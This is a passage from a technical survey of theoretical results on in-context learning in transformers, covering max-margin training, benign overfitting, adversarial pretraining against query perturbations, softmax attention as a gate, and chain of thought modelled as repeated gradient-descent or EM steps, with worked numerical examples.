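Here $x_\tau$ is the query of task $\tau$, $y_\tau$ is its label, and $\hat\mu_\tau$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ over the task's demonstrations. Each constraint requires $W$ to classify one training query correctly by a fixed margin, and $W_{\text{MM}}$ is the smallest matrix that meets all the constraints. Predicted labels depend only on the direction of $W$, so Frei and Vardi prove their guarantees for $W_{\text{MM}}$.

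This margin is over training tasks. It differs from the margin over the demonstrations in a single prompt, which Zhang and Cao (2026) study in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. They construct a deep softmax network in which each layer takes one step of normalized gradient descent on the demonstrations. As layers are added, the output tends towards the max-margin classifier for that prompt. They assume that the labels are noiseless and that a plane through the origin separates the two classes.

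Let $R_{\text{train}}$ be the distance of the class means from the origin. When the covariance is the identity, the theorem requires $R_{\text{train}}$ to be well above $\sqrt d$, the typical length of the noise vector. In 100 dimensions, that means well above 10. Even at a distance of 10, a classifier using the true means would make fewer than one mistake in $10^{23}$ queries, so the training tasks are almost unambiguous.

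When tasks are this easy, on the order of $\sqrt d$ training tasks, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to train the matrix's $d^2$ entries, and each task needs only one demonstration. In 10,000 dimensions, that is about a hundred tasks for 100 million weights, times constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

Training on so few tasks can work because the task means point in random directions. The max-margin matrix $W$ is a weighted sum of the products $y_\tau\hat\mu_\tau x_\tau^\top$, each of which is roughly $\mu_\tau\mu_\tau^\top$. Their diagonal entries are never negative, so they add up, while the off-diagonal entries have random signs and partly cancel. For a new mean $\mu$, the useful part of the score is $\mu^\top W\mu$, which is close to $\|\mu\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(W)/d$. The proof therefore only has to show that $\mathrm{tr}(W)$ is large compared with $\|W\|_F$.

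Once $B$ is at least proportional to $d$, the trace and the norm are related, up to logarithmic factors, as they are for a multiple of the identity. The same relation would hold for $\Lambda^{-1}$ if no variance were extreme, so the theorem does not show that the network performs LDA with a stored covariance. With means this far apart, classifying the training queries hardly depends on the shape of the clusters.

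### Weaker signal and wrong labels at test time

The test prompt can be much harder than the training prompts. Its means lie at a distance $R_{\text{test}}$, which can be smaller than $R_{\text{train}}$, and each label is wrong with probability $p<\frac12$. The covariance must still be $\Lambda$.

The network tolerates wrong labels because it only averages. A wrongly labelled example contributes $-\mu$ instead of $\mu$, so if a share $\hat p$ of the $M$ labels is wrong, the average is

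$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i = (1-2\hat p)\,\mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\,z,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with the covariance of the clouds. Wrong labels shorten the estimate of the mean but don't turn it. With 20% wrong labels, the estimate keeps 60% of its length.

Suppose that $W$ and the covariance are both the identity. The score of a new query then contains a signal of size $(1-2\hat p)R_{\text{test}}^2$. Noise in the query adds an error of about $R_{\text{test}}$, and the noise in the query and in the demonstrations together add one of about $\sqrt{d/M}$. The signal wins if $R_{\text{test}}$ is well above 1 and $R_{\text{test}}^2$ is well above $\sqrt{d/M}$. Frei and Vardi's bound on the error for identity covariance has the same structure:

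$$p + 2e^{-cM} + 2e^{-c\rho\sqrt d} + 4e^{-c\rho R_{\text{test}}} + 2e^{-c\rho\sqrt M R_{\text{test}}^2/\sqrt d}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the smaller of $B/d$ and 1, divided by a squared logarithm, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how close $p$ is to one half. The leading $p$ is unavoidable because the query's label may also be wrong. The number of tasks $B$ must be well above $\sqrt d$, because the third term is small only if $\rho\sqrt d$ is large.

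With clean labels, a single demonstration can be enough if $R_{\text{test}}$ is above roughly $d^{1/4}$. In 10,000 dimensions this is 10, whereas the training means had to be much more than 100 from the origin. More demonstrations lower the required $R_{\text{test}}$, eventually to a constant, up to logarithmic factors.

The training labels were all correct, so the network handles a kind of error that never occurred in training. Frei and Vardi leave open what would happen if some training labels were wrong. In that case there may be no matrix that meets the constraints, and any matrix that does has fitted the wrong labels, so their proof method no longer guarantees good predictions.

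### Benign overfitting in context

In high dimensions the same network can reproduce every label in its prompt, including the wrong ones, and still label new queries almost as well as possible. Frei and Vardi call this benign overfitting in-context. The network overfits if, with high probability, it returns the label given in the prompt for all $M$ demonstrations when each is presented again as the query. The overfitting is benign if the error on fresh queries is at most $p$ plus a vanishing amount.

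Their illustration is a list of countries and capitals with one mistake, "UK: Glasgow". A model that overfits benignly would answer "Glasgow" for the UK but still answer "Ottawa" for Canada. The example only illustrates the idea, since the theorem concerns Gaussian clusters with identity covariance.

The arithmetic is simplest if $W$ is again the identity. When demonstration $k$ returns as the query, $M$ times its score in favour of its given label is

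$$\|x_k\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq k}(y_ix_i)^\top(y_kx_k).$$

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $M=25$ and $R_{\text{test}}=10$, five of the 25 labels are wrong, and $k$ is one of those five. The first term is about 10,100. The other 24 demonstrations mostly have correct labels, so they contribute about $-1{,}600$, with a random error of roughly 500. The sum is far above zero, so the network repeats the wrong label. For a fresh query, the first term is missing and the 25 demonstrations add up to about 1,500 in favour of the true class, with a random error of about 520. The network therefore predicts the wrong class about 0.2% of the time.

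Memorisation in this model comes from geometry. Two independent noise vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a demonstration resembles itself far more than it resembles any other. It requires $d$ to be much larger than both $M$ and $MR_{\text{test}}^2$. Combined with the condition for good predictions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

$$\sqrt{d/M} \;\ll\; R_{\text{test}}^2 \;\ll\; d/M.$$

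In the example, $R_{\text{test}}^2$ is 100, which lies between the limits of 20 and 400. Below this range the network memorises but predicts badly, and above it the network predicts well without memorising. Frei and Vardi found all three regimes in networks that they trained for 300 steps, although the theorem is about training that continues indefinitely. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, have since tested the same model over a wider range of parameters.

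A large $d$ alone does not put a language model in this range. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries per vector, but the proof also requires noise of similar size in every direction. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, two examples are no longer nearly perpendicular, and the first term no longer dominates. A language model could also repeat a wrong label by copying it from the prompt, so observing the same behaviour would not show which mechanism produced it.

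### Covariances that rotate from task to task

Frei and Vardi's network still has one fixed matrix for all tasks. Kumano studies tasks where no single fixed matrix is right for all of them. Each task has its own random rotation or reflection $U$, so its class means are $U\mu$ and $-U\mu$ and both classes have covariance $U\Lambda U^\top$, where the vector $\mu$ and the matrix $\Lambda$ are the same for all tasks.

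The best direction for separating the classes is $U\Lambda^{-1}\mu$. Because no direction is special across tasks, the best single matrix is a multiple of the identity, so one layer can only use the plain difference of the means, along $U\mu$. With $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and $\mu=(1,2)$, that direction gives 88.7% accuracy, while the best classifier reaches 92.1%.

Further layers help because demonstrations can then act on one another. In the simplest version of Kumano's construction, every layer leaves the input vectors alone and updates the entry below them, which starts as the label $y_j$ for a demonstration and as 0 for the query. Layer $\ell$ adds to the entry of column $j$ the amount

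$$\frac{\xi_\ell}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \hat y_i\,x_i^\top x_j,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the current entry of demonstration $i$ and $\xi_\ell$ is a trained number. For a long prompt, the first layer gives the query the score $\xi_1(U\mu)^\top x_{\text{query}}$. It also changes the entries of the demonstrations, to $y_j+\xi_1(U\mu)^\top x_j$. The second layer multiplies these new entries by the inputs and averages, which brings in the average of $x_ix_i^\top$. That average is $USU^\top$ with $S=\Lambda+\mu\mu^\top$, so it contains the rotated covariance. The query's score after two layers is the inner product of $x_{\text{query}}$ with

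$$U\big[(\xi_1+\xi_2)\,\mu + \xi_1\xi_2\,S\mu\big].$$

Each layer only needs to multiply one vector by the rotated covariance, so the network uses this matrix without estimating its entries individually.

Because $S\mu$ is a combination of $\Lambda\mu$ and $\mu$, $L$ layers of this kind produce combinations of $\mu,\Lambda\mu,\dots,\Lambda^{L-1}\mu$. Suppose that $\mu$ has components along the eigenvectors of $q$ distinct eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ (Kumano writes $r$ for this number). A polynomial of degree $q-1$ can pass through any $q$ points with distinct inputs, so some polynomial of this degree equals $1/\lambda$ at each of these eigenvalues $\lambda$. Applying that polynomial in $\Lambda$ to $\mu$ gives exactly $\Lambda^{-1}\mu$. It uses the powers of $\Lambda$ from 0 to $q-1$, which gives the condition $L\ge q$.

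In the example, $\mu=(1,2)$ and $\Lambda\mu=(1,8)$, and

$$\Lambda^{-1}\mu = (1,\tfrac12) = \tfrac54\,\mu-\tfrac14\,\Lambda\mu,$$

so two layers suffice. If $\mu$ were $(1,0)$, it would touch only the eigenvalue 1 and one layer would do. A cloud in 100 dimensions whose variances take only two values also needs just two layers.

Kumano proves that $q$ layers are always enough, and that the error then exceeds the best possible one by an amount of order one over the number of demonstrations. Fewer can also work. In a test with $d=100$ and $q=10$, ten-layer networks essentially reached the best error, and a two-layer network came close. One likely reason is that these networks could also update the input vectors, which builds up powers of $\Lambda$ faster and lets two layers reach $\Lambda^3\mu$. A nearly optimal error also doesn't require exactly the optimal direction.

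The covariance is still partly known in advance, because the weights store a polynomial that fits the eigenvalues of the training tasks, and the prompt supplies only the directions. If the second variance in the example were 9 at test time instead of 4, the same two-layer network would compute $\frac54(1,2)-\frac14(1,18)=(1,-2)$, but the right direction is $(1,\frac29)$. Its accuracy would be 31%, worse than guessing, while the best possible accuracy is 88.5%.

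### What adversarial pretraining adds

Kumano's main interest is robustness. After the network has read a clean prompt, an adversary may shift the query by up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in whichever direction does the most damage. Adversarial pretraining minimises the loss under the worst such shift, on many tasks, before the weights are frozen. The best direction against this adversary is

$$U(\Lambda+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad\text{where } \tau\,\|(\Lambda+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

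The extra $\tau$ makes every variance look larger, which matters most for coordinates with little noise. Let $\mu=(0.3,\,2)$, let the variances be 0.01 and 1, and let the adversary shift queries by up to 0.5. Standard LDA relies almost entirely on the first coordinate, where the classes are cleanly separated but only 0.6 apart, and a shift of 0.5 moves most queries across the boundary. These are the error rates that Kumano's formulas give:

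| | Direction (before rotation) | Error on clean queries | Error on shifted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | $(30,\,2)$ | 0.02% | 71% |
| Best against the adversary | $(1.13,\,1.59)$ | 1.4% | 5.5% |

With unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard pretraining leads to the first row and adversarial pretraining to the second. More data therefore can't make a standard network robust unless $q=1$, when the two directions coincide. With $B$ tasks and prompts of length $N$, the adversarially trained network's robust error exceeds the best possible by at most order $1/\sqrt B+1/N$, for every rotation.

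Robustness reduces clean accuracy, as the table shows, and requires more demonstrations. When the means have length $\sqrt d$ and the adversary can cancel all but a constant part of that, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed margin of the best clean error, while doing the same for the robust error takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ demonstrations.

The theorem about adversarial pretraining concerns the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. Kumano proves convergence of gradient flow only for two layers and $q\le2$, with a single trained matrix.

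Kumano also trained six-layer softmax transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart from 50 labelled examples per class, and tested them on classes not seen in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The effect therefore has the same direction with softmax attention and non-Gaussian inputs.

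Kumano notes that all tasks share one mean and one covariance up to rotation, so even an unseen task belongs to a structured family. The theory does not yet cover tasks with their own means or covariances, or inputs that are not Gaussian. Kumano also says it is unknown whether the approach is useful at the scale of modern pretraining.

### Softmax attention as a gate

The deeper networks in these proofs still use linear attention. Gabet and colleagues analyse softmax attention by letting the prompt become infinitely long, which removes most of the difficulty. The attention layer then depends only on the distribution of the tokens, and for Gaussian tokens it has an exact formula.

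In a softmax attention layer with value matrix $V$ and $A=(W^K)^\top W^Q$, a query vector $z$ gives a token $x$ a weight proportional to $e^{x^\top Az}$. If the tokens come from a single Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Lambda$, multiplying its density by this weight and normalizing gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $m+\Lambda Az$. In the long-prompt limit, the layer therefore returns $V(m+\Lambda Az)$, a linear function of the query plus a constant. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses this to extend the regression results of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett to softmax attention, for centred Gaussian inputs and sufficiently long prompts.

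With several clouds the softmax matters again. Let cloud $k$ have mean $m_k$ and share $\pi_k$, and let all clouds have the covariance $\Lambda$. Each cloud shifts as before, and its total weight is $\pi_k$ times $e^{m_k^\top Az}$ times a factor that is the same for all clouds and cancels. The output is

$$V\Lambda Az + V\sum_k \alpha_k(z)\,m_k, \qquad \alpha_k(z)=\mathrm{softmax}_k\big(\log\pi_k+m_k^\top Az\big).$$

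The first term is a linear map. The second is a gate that averages the cluster means with query-dependent weights $\alpha_k(z)$. When one weight is close to one, the layer in effect selects that cluster. Linear attention mixes the clusters in the same proportions $\pi_k$ for every query.

### Classification does not need the gate

For two classes, Gabet and colleagues feed the layer tokens that consist of an input and its label. The output at a query $x$ is then a linear function plus one sigmoid,

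$$w^\top x+b+h\,\sigma(s_0+s^\top x),$$

where $w$, $b$, $h$ and $s$ depend on the attention weights and on the clouds, and $s_0$ is the log-odds of the class frequencies. The score of the best classifier is linear plus a constant, so the network has to neutralise the sigmoid. It can set the height $h$ to zero, or set $s$ to zero so that the sigmoid is constant and merges with $b$.

The nonlinear part is unnecessary, but it could still have made training harder. Gabet and colleagues prove that if the class means are not exactly opposite, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. This does not prove that training succeeds, because the loss can approach its minimum while the weights grow without bound. They prove convergence from starting points close to a solution with $h=0$ and $s\neq0$. They prove convergence from farther away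 only for balanced classes with opposite means and a starting point that depends on the mean and covariance.

In all of these results the two class means, $m_1$ and $m_{-1}$, are fixed, so the weights can store the task. One of the explicit solutions does so by setting a block of the key-query weights to $-\frac12(m_1-m_{-1})$.

For two balanced, round clouds with variance 1 and means 2 and $-2$ along some line, that solution is 97.7% accurate. If we keep the weights fixed and swap the two labels throughout the prompt, accuracy falls to 2.3% because every predicted label stays the same. In the formula, $w^\top x$ doesn't change, and the other terms add up to something of the same sign.

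### Denoising does

Denoising needs the gate. Here the layer receives a point $z$ that came from one of two clouds, with noise added, and has to estimate the original point. Let the clouds have variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction, let the noise have variance $\xi^2$, and let both means be equally far from the origin. The estimate with the lowest squared error is

$$\theta z+(1-\theta)\big(\beta_1(z)\,m_1+\beta_2(z)\,m_2\big),$$

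where $\theta=\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\xi^2)$ is the clouds' share of the total variance and $\beta_k(z)$ is the probability that $z$ came from cloud $k$. This has the same two parts as softmax attention. A single head multiplies both parts by the same matrix $V$, so it is exact only if $\gamma^2=\xi^2$. Two heads are always enough.

For any fixed prompt, linear attention returns a linear function of the query, but the best estimate is not linear. With clouds around 3 and $-3$, $\gamma^2=1$ and $\xi^2=4$, the best estimate for an observation of 1 is 1.5. For an observation of 10 it is 4.4, since the original point was almost certainly near 3. The best linear rule multiplies by 0.71 and returns 0.7 and 7.1. Gabet and colleagues prove that the error of a linear attention network exceeds the optimum by at least a fixed amount, however many layers or heads it has.

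Gabet and colleagues also let the task vary in denoising. Each prompt contains unlabelled noisy points from a mixture with new means and proportions, while $\gamma^2$ and $\xi^2$ stay the same. With one fixed set of weights, a layer with two heads, residual connections (which add a head's input to its output) and a final linear map gives the best estimate for every such mixture. The first head computes the shares $\beta_k(z)$ and the average of the means from the prompt. The second passes the query through unchanged, so that the final map can correct the linear part. The weights contain only the two variances and the means come from the prompt, just as the linear theory stores the covariance in the weights and takes the means from the prompt. Gabet and colleagues construct this solution by hand, and list as open questions how training would find it and what happens with finite prompts.

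### How long a prompt has to be

The infinite prompt is a stronger assumption for softmax than for linear attention. Linear attention averages products of roughly bounded size, but softmax averages exponentials, so a few tokens with very high scores can dominate the sum. Boursier and Boyer bound the expected squared gap between a prompt of $n$ tokens and the infinite limit by a multiple of $\ln(n)/n^{c/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how widely the tokens spread, so doubling the spread cuts the exponent to a quarter.

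In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) measured how fast attention converges to its infinite-prompt limit on long texts in BERT and BigBird, two pretrained transformers. Convergence was slower than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate for an ordinary average. Their theory attributes the slowdown to large attention scores. In the extreme case, where the softmax puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, the gap for Gaussian tokens shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving the gap then means going from $n$ tokens to $n^4$, for example from 100 to 100 million. A gate that selects one cluster sharply also needs large scores, so the infinite-prompt formula is least reliable where softmax attention differs most from linear attention.

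## Proofs that treat chain of thought as repeated algorithm steps

Kumano's network needs several layers because one linear layer can combine the demonstrations only once. A single layer can do several rounds of computation if each run reads the output of the last. Language models do something similar in chain of thought, when they write intermediate steps and read them before answering. Two constructions make this precise by treating each step as one iteration of a known algorithm, which is gradient descent in one and a clustering method in the other.

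### One gradient step per thought

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, use the standard regression task, with noiseless labels and inputs of identity covariance. Their network has to output the vector $w$ instead of the label of a query. They prove that without chain of thought the best one-layer linear transformer takes a single gradient step from zero, with step size $N/(N+d+1)$. The trained network of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett shrinks its predictions by the same factor.

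One step does not eliminate the error. Guessing zero gives an expected squared error of $d$, and the best single step lowers it to $d(d+1)/(N+d+1)$. With 10 dimensions and 20 noiseless demonstrations, 35% of the error remains, even though the demonstrations determine the 10 unknowns exactly.

With chain of thought, the prompt ends in a token that holds a current estimate $w_t$, starting from zero. The layer computes a better estimate, appends it as a new token and runs again. Attention suits this job well. The score between the newest thought token and demonstration $i$ is the prediction error $x_i^\top w_t-y_i$, and the value of the demonstration is $-\eta x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Averaging the products and adding the old estimate gives

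$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^\top w_t-y_i)\,x_i,$$

which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. In a direction where the demonstrations have variance $s$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta s$. When $N$ exceeds $d$ by a logarithmic factor, a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ brings the total error below an inverse power of $d$. A single step leaves an error that grows with $d$.

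Huang and colleagues also prove that training can find these weights. For each training prompt, they compute the correct gradient-descent estimates $w_1, w_2, \dots$, put them into the prompt, and train the layer to predict each next one. This is teacher forcing, so the network never reads its own output during training. They train two matrices, which makes the loss non-convex, and start from a convenient point where every block that the solution does not need is zero and the two trained blocks are symmetric with the same eigenvectors. Another parameter stays fixed at $-1$.

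At test time the network reads its own output, so small errors could build up over the chain. Huang and colleagues prove that the sum of the errors stays small. Gradient descent helps because every step that shrinks the distance to $w$ also shrinks the errors from earlier steps.

In their experiment, with $d=10$, $N=20$ and $\eta=0.4$, the weights started at random values and still settled into the pattern the theory predicts. Ten thought steps brought the error close to zero, and 40 lowered it further. The error probably shrinks most slowly in directions where the 20 random inputs happen to vary little. Where the sample variance is 0.1, each step removes only 4% of the remaining error, so about two thirds is left after ten steps and about a fifth after 40.

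### What repetition does for the covariance

The repeated layer also relaxes the assumption of known covariance. Each step multiplies the current estimate by the covariance of the demonstrations in the prompt, so the weights don't need to store its inverse. Huang and colleagues prove that the network, trained only on inputs with identity covariance, recovers $w$ even when the test covariance differs, provided that every variance lies safely between 0 and $2/\eta$.

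For $\eta=0.4$, the upper limit on the variance $s$ is 5. With test covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the factors $1-\eta s$ are $-0.6$ and $0.6$, so ten steps leave 0.6% of the error in each coordinate. A one-step network trained on the same data would estimate the first coordinate of $w$ as four times too large, however long the prompt. But if all inputs are three times as large as in training, the variances are 9 and the factor is $-2.6$. Ten steps then multiply the error by about 14,000, so a longer chain of thought makes the answer worse.

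### Clustering the unlabelled inputs

Liu and Yang apply the same idea to classification with few labels. Each prompt has $M$ labelled and $K$ unlabelled inputs from $c$ spherical clusters of variance $\sigma^2$, and the network has to label all the unlabelled ones. The cluster means change from prompt to prompt.

The network could estimate each class mean by averaging if every input had a label, and it could label each input by the nearest mean if it knew the means. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between these two problems. The expectation step uses the current estimates of the means to compute the probability that each unlabelled input belongs to each class. The maximisation step then recomputes each mean as an average of the inputs, weighted by these probabilities.

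Suppose two clouds on a line each have variance 1, the current estimates of their means are 1 and $-1$, and the unlabelled inputs are 3, 1, $-1.5$ and $-2.5$. The inputs' probabilities of belonging to the first cloud are 99.8%, 88%, 4.7% and 0.7%. The new estimate for each cloud is the average of the inputs weighted by their probabilities of belonging to it, which gives 1.96 and $-1.83$. If the first two inputs came from the first cloud and the others from the second, true labels would give averages of 2 and $-2$, so one round moves the estimates most of the way there.

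In Liu and Yang's construction, each thought token holds the current estimate of one class mean, and every step of the chain adds $c$ new tokens. The update is

$$\hat\mu_k^{(t+1)}=\hat\mu_k^{(t)}+\frac{\eta_t}{K}\sum_{j}p_{kj}\,\big(x_j-\hat\mu_k^{(t)}\big),\qquad p_{kj}=\mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(-\frac{\|x_j-\hat\mu_k^{(t)}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the unlabelled inputs and $\eta_t=\alpha/(t+t_0)$ shrinks as the chain gets longer. This moves each estimate only part of the way to the weighted average. With $\eta_t=1$, the first estimate in the example would go from 1 to 1.46. Four layers carry out one such update:

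| Layer | Attention | What it computes | Step of EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | softmax | the probabilities $p_{kj}$ | expectation |
| 2 | linear | the sum of $p_{kj}$ over the inputs, by which the layer shrinks the old estimate | maximisation |
| 3 | linear | the sum of $p_{kj}x_j$, which the layer adds to the estimate | maximisation |
| 4 | ReLU | the average of the labelled inputs in each class, at the first step only | starting point |

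In the first layer, each unlabelled input attends to the thought tokens. The softmax weights are the class probabilities, as in the gate that Gabet and colleagues analyse, except that the means now come from the chain. Older estimates are still in the prompt, so the score includes a bonus that grows with the step number and gives the latest estimates most of the weight. The fourth layer replaces the softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Its score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t)$ for a labelled input of the right class and zero for the others, so the layer switches off after the first step. Liu and Yang also assume that the feed-forward block in each layer, a small network that acts on one token at a time, can compute any function they need with negligible error.

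The labelled inputs therefore set the starting point and play no further part. The unlabelled ones do the rest.

### The price of an unlabelled input

Liu and Yang prove that with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ the squared error, summed over all the class means, is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{M+K^{1/4}}.$$

In the denominator, 10,000 unlabelled inputs count as much as 10 labelled ones, and 160,000 count as much as 20. The chain needs at least $K^{1/4}$ steps. The proof also requires well-separated clusters and enough labelled inputs for the starting estimates to land near the true means.

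The proof also sets $K^{1/4}=t+t_0$ and makes $t_0$ proportional to $M$ for a given $\epsilon$, so it only covers prompts in which $K^{1/4}$ is at least some multiple of $M$. In that range, the $M$ in the denominator changes the bound by at most a constant factor, which is consistent with an algorithm that uses the labels only once.

The fourth root probably comes from the proof, not the algorithm. Liu and Yang bound the gap between the update on $K$ inputs and the update on infinitely many, which would normally be of order $1/\sqrt K$. They require this bound to fail with probability at most $e^{-\sqrt K}$, or $e^{-100}$ for 10,000 inputs, which weakens it to $K^{-1/4}$. They then include the gap itself in the squared error, although the exact expression multiplies it by the current distance from the true means. Keeping that factor would make the squared error proportional to the square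 of the gap. With both steps tightened, an unlabelled input might be nearly as useful as a labelled one when the clouds are far apart, though nobody has proved this for the construction.

Liu and Yang also bound how much more often the network mislabels inputs than a classifier with the true means, and get $1/\sqrt{M+K^{1/4}}$. They compare this with a lower limit of $1/\sqrt M$ for any method that uses labelled inputs alone, and conclude that the unlabelled inputs give a strict improvement. They cite *Minimax Gaussian Classification & Clustering* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2017) for the limit, but that paper's abstract gives a rate of $1/M$ for Fisher's linear discriminant (the classical form of LDA) once there are enough samples. A limit of $1/\sqrt M$ makes sense if the clouds may lie arbitrarily close together, but Liu and Yang's proof rules that out.

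So the comparison fails as stated, but the bound on mislabelling is too pessimistic because it counts every disagreement with the best classifier as a full extra error. Disagreements happen near the boundary, where the best classifier is wrong almost half the time, so each one adds little error. Counting only that added error should give a rate of about $1/(M+K^{1/4})$, which again beats $1/M$ when $K^{1/4}$ is much larger than $M$.

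### What training has to learn

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. Liu and Yang also give a theorem about training, but it covers much less than the construction. They freeze the last three layers at the values they worked out by hand and train only the first, again with teacher forcing. The loss compares the first layer's class probabilities with those from a reference algorithm, which runs EM on each prompt and computes the probabilities using the true covariance. According to the theorem, the trained matrix $W$ converges to the inverse covariance at a linear rate.

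Because the Gaussian clusters are spherical, the inverse covariance is $1/\sigma^2$ times the identity. Training therefore has to find, in effect, one number, and the training targets already depend on that number.

The theorem also assumes that the entries of $W$ are initially independent Gaussian numbers, but the proof starts from a multiple of the identity and shows that $W$ remains one. For $d=3$, the proof therefore tracks one number instead of nine. It sets the reference means equal to the true means at every step, so the problem never changes along the chain and the number of steps has no effect. It also treats the average of a product of two class probabilities as the product of their averages, which is correct only if the probabilities are the same for every input. For well-separated clouds, the probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the loss is almost flat around its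 minimum and training would be far slower than the theorem suggests.

The conclusion probably holds without the stated rate. The class scores are linear in $W$, so the cross-entropy is convex, as in the proof of Shen, Zhou and colleagues. The inverse covariance reproduces the reference probabilities exactly, whatever the reference means are, so it is the minimum. Gradient descent with small steps should therefore also reach it from a random start.

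### The experiment

Liu and Yang trained a network with this architecture on prompts with 3 classes in 3 dimensions, 5 labelled inputs and 5 thought steps. The class means were standard Gaussian vectors, and the clouds had variance 0.7 or 1.5. They compared prompts with 1, 10 and 20 unlabelled inputs; the case with 1 is ordinary in-context learning. After enough training, more unlabelled inputs gave better estimates of the means and more accurate labels, and the gain was larger for the tighter clouds. They also report that the network outperformed the Bayes-optimal classifier that uses only the labelled inputs.

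This confirms the direction of the effect but hardly tests the rate, because going from 1 to 20 unlabelled inputs raises $M+K^{1/4}$ only from 6 to 7.1, which lowers the bound by 16%. The clouds also overlap considerably, with two means typically about 2.4 apart, or two to three standard deviations. The experiment is therefore outside the well-separated case that the theorem covers.

With so few labels, the starting estimates are crude. If the five labels are independent draws, as in the theory, 38% of prompts have no example of at least one class, and the estimate for that class starts at zero. The formula also divides by the expected number of examples rather than the actual number, so a class with three of the five starts at 1.8 times the average of its examples. Part of the gain over ordinary in-context learning may come from correcting these starting estimates. Whether unlabelled inputs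 help a pretrained language model is a separate question.

### The same gain without written steps

A transformer can carry out algorithm steps without writing them down. In *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) study two round clouds with opposite means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ of length 1. They hide each label with some probability, entering it in the prompt as 0. They prove that the best one-layer linear transformer classifies with the average of the labelled inputs alone. In their experiments with about 10 labelled inputs, raising the number of unlabelled inputs to about 10,000 made no difference to a one-layer network.

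Networks with two or more layers did improve. The first layer can give each unlabelled input a provisional label, its inner product with the current estimate of $\mu$, and the next layer can average the inputs again using these labels as weights. Li and colleagues interpret this as a form of EM. As in Kumano's network, each round multiplies the estimate by the covariance of all the inputs, which here is close to $\mu\mu^\top+\sigma^2I$ for a long prompt. This multiplies the component along $\mu$ by $1+\sigma^2$ and every other component by $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$, each round doubles the ratio of signal to noise, so three rounds multiply it by eight. The network still needs labels to tell which of the two clouds is positive.

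The number of rounds a network can express grows like $3^L$ with the number of layers $L$, because a layer can update the inputs as well as the labels. A network can also carry out multiple rounds by running the same layers in a loop. Li and colleagues tried this with existing models for tabular data, which read each example as a single token, as the theory assumes. They fed the models' provisional labels back to them several times, which significantly improved predictions on real datasets with few labels compared with a single pass.

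Huang and colleagues find the same equivalence in regression, where looping a layer about $\log d$ times also beats a single pass. In these proofs, chain of thought adds depth by reusing the same weights, and the thought tokens carry the estimate from one pass to the next.

### Thoughts as a sequence of subtasks

Another group of theories makes assumptions about text instead of Gaussian vectors. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every document in the pretraining data has a latent task, a hidden variable that determines how likely each next token is. For example, "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German" or "a physicist". Demonstrations such as "Marie Curie was a chemist" make the task of naming professions more probable and other tasks less probable. On this account, in-context learning means inferring which pretraining task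 the prompt belongs to, whereas the networks above compute a new estimate from numbers.

In Jiao and colleagues' model of chain of thought, each step can have its own latent task. In one example, a word problem about a man who has 4 boxes of 5 chocolates and gives 2 away, the first step multiplies, the second subtracts, and the third states the answer. Pretraining has covered each subtask but never this sequence, which the worked examples in the prompt reveal.

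The central assumption is that text is nearly Markov. Once a delimiter ends a demonstration, the earlier text changes the log-probability of any later token by at most a small number $\phi$. They also assume that any two sequences of subtasks compatible with the prompt differ in more than $s$ steps. With $M$ demonstrations, the part of the error that comes from confusing one sequence with another then shrinks like

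$$\big(e^{2n\phi}\,c_1\,\varepsilon\big)^{Ms},$$

where $n$ is the maximum length of a document, $c_1$ limits how much more common one task may be than another, and $\varepsilon$ measures the ambiguity of the steps. For ordinary in-context learning, the exponent of the corresponding term is $M$. If the best guess for each subtask has a probability of at least 90%, then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.11. With $c_1=5$ and $\phi=0$, three demonstrations reduce the term to 0.17 when the exponent is 3, and to 0.03 when $s=2$ doubles it.

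This result needs $\phi$ to be extremely small. For documents of 1,000 tokens and $\phi=0.01$, the factor $e^{2n\phi}$ is about 500 million, so more demonstrations would make the bound worse.

Another term in the full bound makes it uninformative in the case of most interest. This term is the difference between the prior probabilities of subtask sequences in pretraining and in reasoning, divided by the probability of the exact prompt. Pretraining documents are assumed to follow a single task throughout, so the full probability of every mixed sequence counts towards the difference. Any particular long prompt has a tiny probability, so the term is far greater than 1 unless mixed sequences are about equally rare. The bound is then useless, because it limits the difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1.

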